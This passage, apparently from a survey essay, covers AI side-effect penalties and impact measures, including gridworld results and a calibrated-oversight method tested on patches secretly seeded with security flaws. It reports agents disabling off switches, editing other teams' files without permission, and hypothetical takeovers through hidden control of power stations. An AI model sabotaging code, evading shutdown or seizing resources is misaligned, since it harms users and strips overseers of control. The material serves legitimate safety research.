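Later researchers asked how well an agent could achieve each goal if it tried, rather than how well the goal would actually be achieved. In a small simulated world, an agent can learn this by exploring.

Victoria Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind introduced one such measure, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A "state" is a complete description of the simulated world. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

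1. It works out the baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing.
2. For every possible state z, it calculates how easily the agent could reach z from the current state and from the baseline. This number is 1 if the agent is already at z, shrinks by a factor such as 0.99 for each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there.
3. It subtracts the current number from the baseline number for each state, and counts the result as zero if z has become easier to reach.
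4. It averages these losses over all N states and subtracts the average, times a weight, from the agent's reward.

As a formula, the penalty is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(baseline, z) − reach(current, z), 0).

This measure's coverage is about as broad as possible, because it counts every state and nobody has to choose variables. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to improve on a simpler penalty that measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline. That penalty is at its maximum whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

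Relative reachability solves this only in part. Suppose a room has 100 vases, each either whole or broken, and the measure ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives 0.999. The eleventh adds only 0.0005, so an agent that has broken ten has little reason to spare the other ninety. The designers could give some states more weight than others, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, but that again requires human judgments.

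The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of features. A world with 20 yes/no features has about a million states and a trillion ordered pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds (small worlds made of squares) and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with auxiliary goals. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers made a mistake in its reward. Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. But a robot that has to preserve its ability to pursue many other goals has a reason not to break the equipment, even if none of those goals is the one the designers really wanted.

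The method is called attainable utility preservation. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(a), the most it could achieve on that goal if it took action a now and then did its best. It compares this with Qᵢ(∅), the most it could achieve if it did nothing for one step. A standard version scores each action as

u(a) − μ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

For example, a robot with three auxiliary goals could achieve 10, 6 and 4 on them if it does nothing. If it walks through a vase, these values become 10, 5 and 1. The changes add up to 4, and dividing by 20 gives a penalty of 0.2. If it walks round the vase and loses a little time, the values are 9.9, 6 and 4, and the penalty is 0.005. With μ at 1, the robot walks round unless the shortcut is worth at least 0.195 more on its task.

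The penalty counts both gains and losses, so it is aimed at agents that gain power as well as those that break things. If the robot seized a workshop that tripled all three values, its penalty would be 2.

Alexander Turner first set out the method in a post called *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which rejected the idea that impact is about a list of variables. In the method's ideal form, the auxiliary goals include every goal that a computer program could express. The post also proposes a natural unit for the penalty. The agent has a device that makes one paperclip, and it regularly estimates the impact of using the device. The designers then set the agent's impact budget as a multiple of that estimate. This would remove some of the guesswork in choosing μ, but the designers would still have to choose the size of the budget.

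### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared these measures in three small worlds. In the first, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent should reach its goal without taking the dish. In the second, the conveyor-belt test of offsetting, the agent should rescue the vase and leave it off the belt. In the third, a box blocks the way, and the agent should take a slightly longer route instead of pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good.

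Each agent trained for 9,000 episodes while gradually exploring less, then ran for 1,000 more without exploring. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 was the best possible performance and 0 was the behaviour they wanted to prevent. The last two columns of the table use the stepwise baseline.

| World | No penalty | Can the agent get back to the baseline? | Relative reachability or attainable utility |
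|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Box | 0 | 0 | close to 1 |

The box is the most informative case, because the agent without a penalty always did the damage and both broader measures prevented it, even though neither was defined in terms of boxes or corners. In the sushi world, the agent without a penalty already behaved well most of the time, and a badly chosen baseline made its behavior worse. When the researchers compared the world with its starting state, both broader measures made the agent take the dish, for a score of 0.

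Another test gave the agent an off switch that it could disable. With the baseline in which the agent never acts, penalties that counted only losses did not stop the agent from disabling the switch. Penalties that also counted gains did stop it, but they also made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty counts changes in both directions and uses a similar baseline, so it might have the same strength and weakness.

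These agents had two kinds of help that a real one would lack. They had a perfect model of the world, which showed what would have happened if they had done nothing. The researchers also tried eight values of the penalty weight μ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure that included safety and was hidden from the agents. Nobody could choose μ this way for a powerful AI, because testing a bad value could cause a catastrophe.

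Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in gridworlds and found that randomly generated auxiliary goals, which carried no information about what the designers wanted, still made agents behave cautiously and do their tasks. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes that work, in which versions of the method compared favourably with relative reachability, a method that preserves the agent's ability to reach states. According to Lindner and colleagues, the auxiliary goals in these tests amounted to reaching particular states, so in practice attainable utility preservation checked a sample of the states that relative reachability checks in full.

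### One goal in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* introduced a set of puzzles based on the Game of Life in 2019 and concluded that both methods needed more research before they could be used in large, changing worlds. The earlier gridworlds had a handful of fixed levels, each with one immediate side effect. SafeLife generates its levels at random, offers many chances to do damage, and lets the damage spread over time. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife in 2020.

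The researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent explore at random, then trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, which the auxiliary goal was to make high. Assigning a random reward to every possible view of the board was impractical because the agent would have needed far too much experience to learn to pursue such a goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of performance.

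Nobody had picked the goal to suit the puzzles, so this is some evidence that a penalty can prevent damage its designers never described. It is much weaker evidence for using a long list of goals. A single goal can depend on many parts of the board, because a change in any of them may affect how well the agent can achieve it. The experiment didn't test whether a million goals would protect more than one goal does.

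### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

By 2026 researchers were applying related ideas to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on whether such agents understand their side effects only tests finished models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, instead builds a penalty into the choice of each action. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with "overseers", which can be anything that scores an action numerically, such as a small language model or a simple safety check.

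For each action a, the method adds up how far every overseer's score differs from its score for a safe default:

Δ(a) = Σ|qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default)|

The agent takes the action with the highest u(a) − μΔ(a). After each action, the system learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and updates the weight:

new μ = old μ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises μ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one.

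Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((μ* − μ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where μ₀ is the starting weight and μ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If μ* is 3 and μ₀ is 0, the extra term is 11/n, or about 0.037 after 300 actions. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

The proof assumes that the default never does harm and that every other action has a penalty above zero. The second assumption rules out the main danger for a list of variables, which is a harm that changes none of them. Overman and Bayati show that if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action scores more than B above the default on the task, a weight of B/κ is enough to prevent harm. With B at 1, a κ of 0.1 requires a weight of 10, and a κ of 0.001 requires a weight of 1,000. But if a harmful action gets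 exactly the same scores as the default, as one that changed no listed variable would, its penalty is zero and no weight will prevent it.

### Do more overseers help?

The main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, putting more effort into some than others. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the safe default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored each patch for anything suspicious. Each copy saw four random files from the project and wasn't told what kind of flaw to expect.

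| Setting | Chosen patch contained a hidden flaw | Chosen patch solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the target, but the supervised agent lost most of its advantage over the default. With a 5% target, it beat the default by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 17 for the unsupervised agent. Some of that loss was desirable, since a patch can solve the problem and still contain a hidden flaw. In a simpler version of the test, the system fell back on the default 66.5% of the time at the same target, even though only 30% of problems came with a sabotaged patch.

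Overman and Bayati also varied the number of overseers, which is the closest test here to tracking a longer list of variables. Using models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and a 5% target, they found a harm rate of 7.1% with one overseer, 5.9% with three and 4.7% with ten. More overseers brought the rate closer to the target, but even one worked fairly well. This is largely because the system learned after every problem whether the chosen patch had contained a flaw, so it could correct μ however poor the scores were. Better scores should mainly let more good work through, but the comparison doesn't include how many problems the agent solved with each number of overseers. The overseers were also copies of one model with the same instructions, so using ten of them is more like tracking ten share indices than ten different kinds of variable.

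A test on text adventure games used more varied overseers. Five of them watched for harm, dishonesty, interference with people's autonomy, unfairness and broken trust. In one game, with a target of 10%, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2% while the agent kept 76% of its reward. In another, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the agent kept about 91%. People chose every category because they care about it, so the test is not evidence for a value-neutral list.

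The experiment that comes closest to tracking world variables uses a small gridworld. An agent crosses a grid of 120 squares inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rise in summer and fall in winter. For each species, the agent has an auxiliary goal of not harming it. When the researchers compared a fixed weight with an adjustable one at nearly the same rate of harm, about 22.5% of steps, the agent earned more reward with the adjustable weight (70 versus 62).

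But a rate of harmful steps doesn't measure how much harm each step does. In two illustrative runs, the adjustable weight reduced the number of animals harmed in summer from 88 to 61 but increased the number harmed in winter from 19 to 55, so the total rose slightly. The problem is more serious for rare disasters. One takeover in 300 actions is a rate of 0.3%, well within a 5% target, and the weight would rise only after the takeover had happened. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

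### Penalizing a harm by name

*The Helpful Agent Problem*, the October 2026 study of agents that do one another favours, penalized one specific harm instead of change in general. Two language-model agents share a code repository. Each may edit only its own files, and a reviewer is supposed to handle requests to change anyone else's. When the reviewer stops responding, the agents often edit their own files to help each other. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious edit breaks software belonging to an absent team, although a more careful edit would help just as much and break nothing.

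In the penalty condition, agents were told that everyone would lose 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team. An agent earned 10 points for passing one of its own tests. The agents also saw a running record of the points they had lost. The table shows GPT-6-Luna's results on 200 trap tasks per condition, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks.

| Condition | All favours | Harmful | Harmless |
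|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harming absent teams | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| No penalty, but a report on which edit broke what | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Harmless ones became more common, because the agents often found a safer way to help. Without the penalty, an agent in one task raised the limit on page size for every team. With it, the agent created a separate limit for the colleague who needed one. In another task, the agent dropped a harmless favour when the penalty was applied.

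In a related test, the researchers named no harm and instead told agents to make only the changes their own tasks required. The agents stopped doing favours completely, including harmless ones that colleagues needed to finish their work. An AI with a heavy penalty on all change could be useless for the same reason.

The detailed report prevented harm about as well as the penalty did and allowed more help, because automatic tests traced each failure to a particular edit. The choice of model mattered even more. With no penalty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks in the main experiment, compared with 25% to 50% for GPT-6-Luna. It usually found the careful edit even though the instructions never mentioned the absent teams' interests.

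### From small worlds to an economy

The experiments with the box, the SafeLife puzzles and the hidden security flaws all support part of Armstrong and Levinstein's hope, since fairly unspecific signals helped prevent damage that nobody had described to the agent or its overseers. Only the comparison of one to ten similar overseers measured how protection grows as coverage gets broader, and going from ten overseers to a million variables is a very large extrapolation.

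The methods also depend on repetition. An agent learns what it could achieve on an auxiliary goal by trying, and the gridworld agents had 10,000 episodes in worlds that reset each time. The self-adjusting weight can correct for failures only after they occur. An economy can't be reset, and an AI that learned its effect on employment by trial and error would do damage as it learned. It would have to rely on forecasts instead. The gridworld tests avoided the difficulty of forecasting by giving the agent a perfect model.

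The tests also involved little searching for loopholes. The sabotaged patches came closest, because the researchers designed the flaws to look like ordinary programming choices. But the agent wrote each patch before the overseers scored it and could not revise it to lower the penalty. An AI whose plan was scored on a list of economic variables could keep revising the plan.

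## Can a long enough list replace knowing what people value?

### The case for listing too much

The best argument for a very long list is that it can include the things people value without the designers knowing which entries those are. Armstrong and Levinstein want to include so many variables that the AI has no room for a large impact, even if each variable is only roughly defined. Suppose people would mind large changes in 10,000 quantities, but nobody can say which 10,000. If the designers list a billion quantities that happen to include these, an AI that avoids large changes to anything on the list also avoids large changes to the quantities that matter. The other 999,990,000 entries are unnecessary, but they seem to do no harm.

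Designers who are unsure about a variable should add it, because leaving out something people care about could be disastrous, while adding something nobody cares about only makes the AI more cautious. The extra variables may even cover things people come to care about later.

A list that doesn't rely on a model of human values also can't fail because of errors in that model. Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, has made this point about impact measures in general. People need an impact measure most when an attempt to teach an AI human values fails, so the measure shouldn't depend on that attempt. If the teaching and the list each fail one time in ten, independently, both fail one time in a hundred. If the designers build the list from what they taught the AI, both could fail one time in ten.

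How far this argument goes depends on how much knowledge the list is supposed to replace. People have defended three different claims:

- Designers need no information about human values.
- They need a little, to choose the variables and decide how much a change in each should count.
- The AI needs nearly complete knowledge of human values, even to have a low impact.

Overshooting would support the claim that no information is needed, provided that the unnecessary entries really are harmless.

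### The yellow light and the nuclear war

By 2019 Armstrong no longer believed that a measure of impact could leave out human values. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he criticized attempts to define low impact in purely abstract terms, including his own. The post opens with a story about scientists who announce a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. The first three turn on a green, a red and a blue light. The scientists can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war.

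Anyone would call the war a large impact and the light a small one. But Armstrong imagines a goal under which a yellow light in that room during that hour is astronomically bad and nothing else is bad at all. By that standard, starting the war is the low-impact choice. The goal is absurd but possible, so an AI that had to be low-impact by *every* possible goal would have to avoid the yellow light no matter what. Armstrong also gives a less artificial example, a goal that includes people's welfare but gives far more weight to the present than the future. By that standard, an AI that doesn't break out and improve the world immediately is letting thousands of people die in agony.

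A list of variables can also fail to distinguish small effects from large ones. Suppose one entry records whether a yellow light is on and another records whether more than a billion people are alive. Switching on the light changes the first from certainly "no" to certainly "yes", and a war that kills most of humanity changes the second from certainly "yes" to certainly "no". If the penalty is the largest change in any variable, the two actions get the same penalty. Adding up the changes would give the war a larger penalty because it affects far more entries, unless the designers have filled the list with entries about the light, such as the brightness at each of a billion points in the room.

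### Vases and convection currents

Armstrong's other example comes from a common test of impact measures, which checks whether an agent avoids breaking a vase. He asks why the agent should preserve the vase and not the convection currents in the room, since it can't restore those exactly either. By the second law of thermodynamics, every action changes something irreversibly.

An example shows how this undermines overshooting. A robot can cross a room directly and break a vase, or take a slightly longer route around it. The list contains the state of the vase and the air speed in each of 10,000 small cubes of air. The direct route changes the air speed in 400 cubes, and the detour changes it in 500. If every changed entry adds 1 to the penalty, the direct route gets a penalty of 401 and the detour gets 500, so the robot is penalized less for breaking the vase than for avoiding it.

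| Cubes of air on the list | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for the detour | Weight the vase needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 401 | 500 | more than 100 |
| 80,000 | 3,201 | 4,000 | more than 800 |

In the lower row, the designers have halved the width of the cubes, so each old cube becomes eight new ones. The longer list makes the problem worse. To protect the vase, somebody has to remove most of the air from the list or give the vase much more weight, and the physics of the room doesn't determine which to choose. The museum guard has made a similar choice without noticing, by ignoring changes to the floor and the air because visitors have to walk and breathe.

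One possible solution is Wentworth's rule of keeping only information that is still relevant far away. A list that recorded the room only an hour later would favour the detour without anyone having to say what they care about, because the air would have settled by then and the vase would still be in pieces. But how long a change lasts is a poor guide to how much it matters. An hour of severe pain may leave no trace, yet it matters more than a footprint in wet cement that lasts for decades.

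Armstrong concludes that somebody has to say which descriptions of the world are important and what counts as a small change in them. He warns that researchers can hide these choices in a model's assumptions and run into trouble when the assumptions no longer hold. In the gridworld experiments, for example, the states recorded boxes, vases and sushi but no air currents, so the researchers had already excluded most of what doesn't matter before the agent calculated any penalty.

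The 2012 proposal also relied on human judgment. *The mathematics of reduced impact* warned that a list might group together worlds "we would find very different" or separate worlds that people consider virtually identical. Both are mistakes only when judged by what people care about.

### People who disagree about morality agree about vases

Armstrong thinks that finding the right descriptions is "strictly easier" than specifying human values in full. People disagree enormously about morality, but much less about how a low-impact AI should behave. Hardly anyone, whatever their politics or culture, would object to telling an AI not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about convection currents. The same instructions would suit many different sets of values.

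This is plausible beyond vases, because people can agree that a change is important without agreeing on whether it is good. Supporters and opponents of a new border would both call it a big change. An impact penalty counts changes for better and for worse alike, so its designers need only this shared judgment. When people disagree about importance itself, the designers can list everything that any sizeable group cares about. If one community treats a hill as sacred and another sees it as a source of gravel, the hill goes on the list. Making such a list takes some knowledge of people but doesn't require settling their disputes.

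The weights needn't be very accurate either, because an AI with a bounded goal gains so little from extreme measures that even a penalty ten times too low may deter it. A commenter on Turner's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) similarly argued that maximizing slightly wrong human values might be catastrophic, but using those values to calculate a penalty probably would not be, so a penalty should require less progress in teaching values to an AI. The designers mainly have to avoid giving something important almost no weight, or giving something like air currents so much weight that the AI can't act.

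Even so, Armstrong did not expect the work to be easy. He had come to believe, mainly because of his many failures, that the right descriptions are much harder to find than everything else. In his experience, other researchers think the mathematics is most of the problem and that someone can add the descriptions later.

### Do impossibility arguments matter in practice?

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that all his counterexamples resemble "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that no method works well on every conceivable problem. People often make progress despite such theorems. For example, no program can correctly determine whether any given program will ever stop, but software tools still find many bugs in the programs people actually write. The commenter thought that an AI that divides the world up sensibly would probably never consider a goal that treats a yellow light as the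 worst thing possible.

Armstrong replied that this was his point, since anyone who dismisses the yellow-light goal as unreasonable needs at least a partial account of which goals are reasonable. He added that he uses formal counterexamples because researchers present their proposals formally. The reader answered that nobody needs a formal definition of "reasonable", and that informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, although it couldn't reduce the chance of failure below one in a billion.

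Armstrong and the reader can both be right, because they were defending different claims. Armstrong's argument refutes the claim that designers need no information about values, and the reader's reply makes it more believable that a little is enough. But the comparison with software tools is only partly reassuring. Most programmers aren't trying to defeat the tool, whereas an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan will tend to find the cases that its penalty handles badly, however rare they are.

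A commenter on Turner's post suggested that the AI itself might judge which variables matter. A useful agent already ignores the air it displaces, because the air makes no difference to its goal. If people matter enough to its plans that it might need to kill them, its model of the world must give them a lot of weight, and the designers would get a useful impact measure without extra work.

This would help with whatever the AI has to take into account, such as armies, power stations and anyone able to switch it off. It would not protect something that people love but the AI has no reason to notice. For example, a songbird that neither helps nor hinders paperclip production might get no more weight than the air.

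### Neutral or useful

Krakovna similarly told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both value-neutral and useful, a point she credited to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. She mentioned an example of Armstrong's in which an agent's shortest path would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody would care if the bucket held ordinary water, but it would matter a great deal if it held some special kind.

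Krakovna wasn't sure how much she liked this example, and overshooting offers an answer. The agent can walk around every bucket, which takes a few extra seconds when the water is ordinary and prevents a loss when it is special. This stops working when there is no easy way around. Every useful action changes thousands of things, so an AI that treated each of them as a bucket of special water could do nothing.

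Another commenter illustrated this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. On a list that included whether the best Go player is human, that entry would have changed as much as it could. Deciding that this change was acceptable takes some knowledge of what people care about.

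One answer to the question *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019) applies the same reasoning to penalties based on random goals. Most randomly chosen goals would be about particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that couldn't see molecules would avoid this problem, because all those arrangements would look the same to it, as they do to people. But people can't see some poisonous gases either, so it might be unwise to limit the agent's senses to human ones. The random goals that worked in small simulated worlds didn't have this problem, because those worlds had no molecules.

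Krakovna doesn't think that an impact measure has to be value-neutral. Designers could build human preferences into how the measure describes the world, how it weights outcomes, or both. For a list of variables, these are the choice of entries and the weight on each. A commenter on the bucket example thought that an agent could infer some of these preferences without asking people, by looking at the state of the world when it starts, since people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, a sealed and labelled bucket is more likely to contain something its owner wants to keep.

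Krakovna was uncertain whether it would be simpler for an AI to pursue human preferences directly if it has to learn them anyway, but she thought a separate penalty might at least be easier for people to inspect. Armstrong and Levinstein saw the same advantage in their formula, where the task can be simple and the purpose of the penalty is clear. Someone reading a list could notice that it gives no weight to rivers, an omission that would be much harder to spot inside a single learned goal that covers everything.

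### Learning which changes are important

Christiano proposed that the AI should learn what is important instead of having its designers write it down. Before changing something, the AI would predict whether a person would call the change problematic, and avoid it if so. An AI that predicted badly would think that people might object to many changes, and if it handled this uncertainty properly, it would be cautious about all of them.

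The AI would use the size of a change as a clue to its importance. Suppose it can't learn the complicated idea of an *important* change but can learn the simpler idea of a *big* one. If 1% of big changes are important, it can assign each big change a 1% chance of being important. A plan with five independent big changes then has about a 5% chance of including an important one, and a plan with 200 has an 87% chance. The AI would avoid the second plan, or ask about it, without knowing which of the 200 changes people would mind. Christiano argued that such an AI should do at least as well as one with a hand-written impact measure, and that learned systems have a much better record than hand-designed ones.

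On this view, a list of variables would still be useful as evidence about what people might mind, but it couldn't replace knowing what they mind. The approach is weakest for small changes that matter a great deal. For example, altering one line of vote-counting software is a tiny change by almost any physical measure, and an AI that had learned mainly from harmless small changes would assign it a low probability of being important.

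Yudkowsky worried that an AI trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable changes might learn a peculiar rule that fits all of them but fails when the AI becomes capable of something new. He compared this to an image classifier that a carefully designed pattern of static can fool. The danger is greater when another part of the AI searches for plans that look safe. If low impact has a simple core that people can understand, they could check what the AI had learned and be more confident about its next increase in power. He also doubted that people could check enough of the AI's predictions to catch a catastrophic action that the AI ranked low on its list of concerns.

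Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky expected a hand-written measure to keep working better than a learned one as AI moved from weak systems with simple plans to smarter ones with plans chosen to *look* harmless. There is little reason to expect this of a list of variables, since a smarter AI would also find more ways around a fixed list. But people can read a list and look for gaps, which they can't easily do with a learned rule.

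Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky defended the claim that long lists make values irrelevant. Christiano wanted the AI to learn some human judgments, while Yudkowsky hoped that low impact had a simple core that would require few such judgments.

### Large harms that move no statistic

Turner's objection applies even to a list with well-chosen entries and weights. "Impact isn't about a list of variables", he wrote in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He argued that people judge an event by how it changes their ability to get what they want. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change but would make no difference to anyone. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who didn't know what money, or anything else, is made of.

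*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* lists counterexamples to its author's earlier theory that impact depends on how much objects change. They include being locked in a room, failing a crucial exam, going blind, losing much of one's memory, and swallowing a pill that makes murder seem acceptable. Each would be a disaster for the person involved without noticeably changing a country's GDP, population or number of buildings.

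A finer list could register some of these, for example by including the number of blind people in each town. Turner accepts that something must be physically different for an event to matter, so a detailed enough list would contain a trace of every harm. But he argues that we can learn little about the size of a harm from the size of its trace.

The hardest cases are changes in what could happen. Suppose an AI hides devices in every power station so that it can cut off the electricity, but expects never to use them. Its forecasts for electricity supply, deaths and share prices would be the same as if the AI had never been switched on, so a list of such variables would produce almost no penalty. But people would have lost control of their power supply. Turner's own measure would register this, because the AI's ability to achieve a goal such as "no electricity in Paris" would rise from almost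 nothing to near certainty.

Measuring people's abilities directly would require knowing what they want. One commenter on Turner's post pointed out that an AI without a detailed understanding of human values and concepts would either do nothing or make many mistakes. Relying on people's beliefs about their abilities doesn't solve this. Another commenter gave the example of people who want to make ghosts happy. An AI that preserved their belief that they could do so might deceive them. Turner added the case of a driver about to realize that the car is heading for a cliff. The realization would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve, so the AI might distract the driver to prevent it.

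Turner's method uses the AI's abilities as a stand-in for people's. He argued that the choice of auxiliary goals might hardly matter for an advanced AI, because power helps with almost any of them, so he claimed that the method needs no notion of human preferences. Part of the disagreement over this claim is about words. Under the definition he used, a quantity is "value-laden" only if working it out takes *lots* of complicated information about human desires, so a measure that used a little such information could still count as value-neutral.

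Turner has also distinguished harms that matter to almost any agent from harms that matter only to agents with particular goals. A meteor hitting the Earth would be bad for nearly everyone on it, whatever they wanted. Torturing people on a distant planet would horrify humans but not an alien that cared only about pebbles. A measure that doesn't include human values has a reasonable chance of detecting the first kind of harm but little chance of detecting the second.

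This suggests that a value-neutral list is most likely to work for detecting a takeover. Designers can choose the variables by asking what an AI would need to take over, such as money, energy, computing power and control over weapons. Answering that takes knowledge of how power works, but hardly any knowledge of what people value. Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted the list mainly to catch an AI before it gained control. But the hidden devices in the power stations show that the list would have to include who is *able* to control these resources, as well as how much electricity people use.

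### Does a powerful AI need to know nearly everything?

In 2021 Armstrong made the much stronger claim that an AI able to reshape the world trades some effects against others in every decision it makes, and needs a good understanding of human values to do this acceptably. His example is an AI that only has to make an exact copy of a strawberry. It can't avoid having effects, because it may order supplies, and people will react to the news that it exists. Suppose its work slightly unbalances the Earth, so that the orbits of the planets will be noticeably different in a billion years. Measured by the mass involved, killing every human would be trivial in comparison, but nobody would want the AI to kill people in order to correct the orbits. If it built tiny robots to gather materials, it would also have to decide whether people could use them afterwards, and which people.

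One commenter suggested that it may be easier to recognize a morally neutral effect than an improvement. Armstrong replied that even a neutral action usually has good and bad effects, and that the AI has to know about both to tell whether they balance. Another commenter imagined a tea-making AI that does nothing and defers to its supervisor whenever no option is clearly acceptable. Armstrong answered that even making tea involves trade-offs, and that an AI able to judge them would already know most of what full alignment requires. The commenter replied that an AI could learn from videos what most people consider normal and uncontroversial, and that making it *want* to follow those norms would take about the same effort however complicated they were.

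Armstrong's 2021 claim goes well beyond his view in 2019, when he thought simplified preferences would be enough. The orbits example supports his earlier view better. An AI needs to know very little about human values to see that people matter more than Neptune's position in a billion years. Who gets the robots is a harder question, but an AI can leave it to people if it recognizes that the decision is theirs. Knowing that people would want a say requires much less knowledge of their values than knowing what they would choose.

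Armstrong's argument is stronger for large tasks. An AI whose goal is to make one paperclip can avoid most trade-offs, because little is lost if it does nothing. An AI that cures cancer can't avoid changing hospitals, pensions and population, so its designers have to decide which of those changes to exempt from the penalty. The designers therefore need to know more about what people value as the task grows, but the argument doesn't prove that they ever need to know all of it.

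Even simple entries depend on what people care about, as an exchange about the weather in the same discussion shows. A commenter objected to Armstrong's claim that people are indifferent to chaotic changes in the weather, since they would steer a hurricane away from a city if they could. Armstrong agreed but thought that people would hardly mind if the same weather arrived six days early or late. An AI that could foresee such a shift would find a change in nearly every entry for daily rainfall but almost none in the yearly totals. Designers who list the totals are assuming that the exact dates don't matter much, which is reasonable for most reservoirs but not for an outdoor wedding.

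Another participant accepted that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values but saw this as a very weak conclusion. They argued that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a lot of information about human values, and that designers would have to try hard to keep such information out of a superintelligent AI. Later models have made this argument more convincing. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually spared the absent teams in the experiments on favours without being told to.

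Designers today could ask a language model to go through a billion candidate variables, discard the air currents and give more weight to the vases. This would take much less human effort than Armstrong had reason to expect in 2019. But if the same model then ran the AI, its blind spots would also be gaps in the list, so the penalty would no longer be an independent check on what the model had learned about human values.
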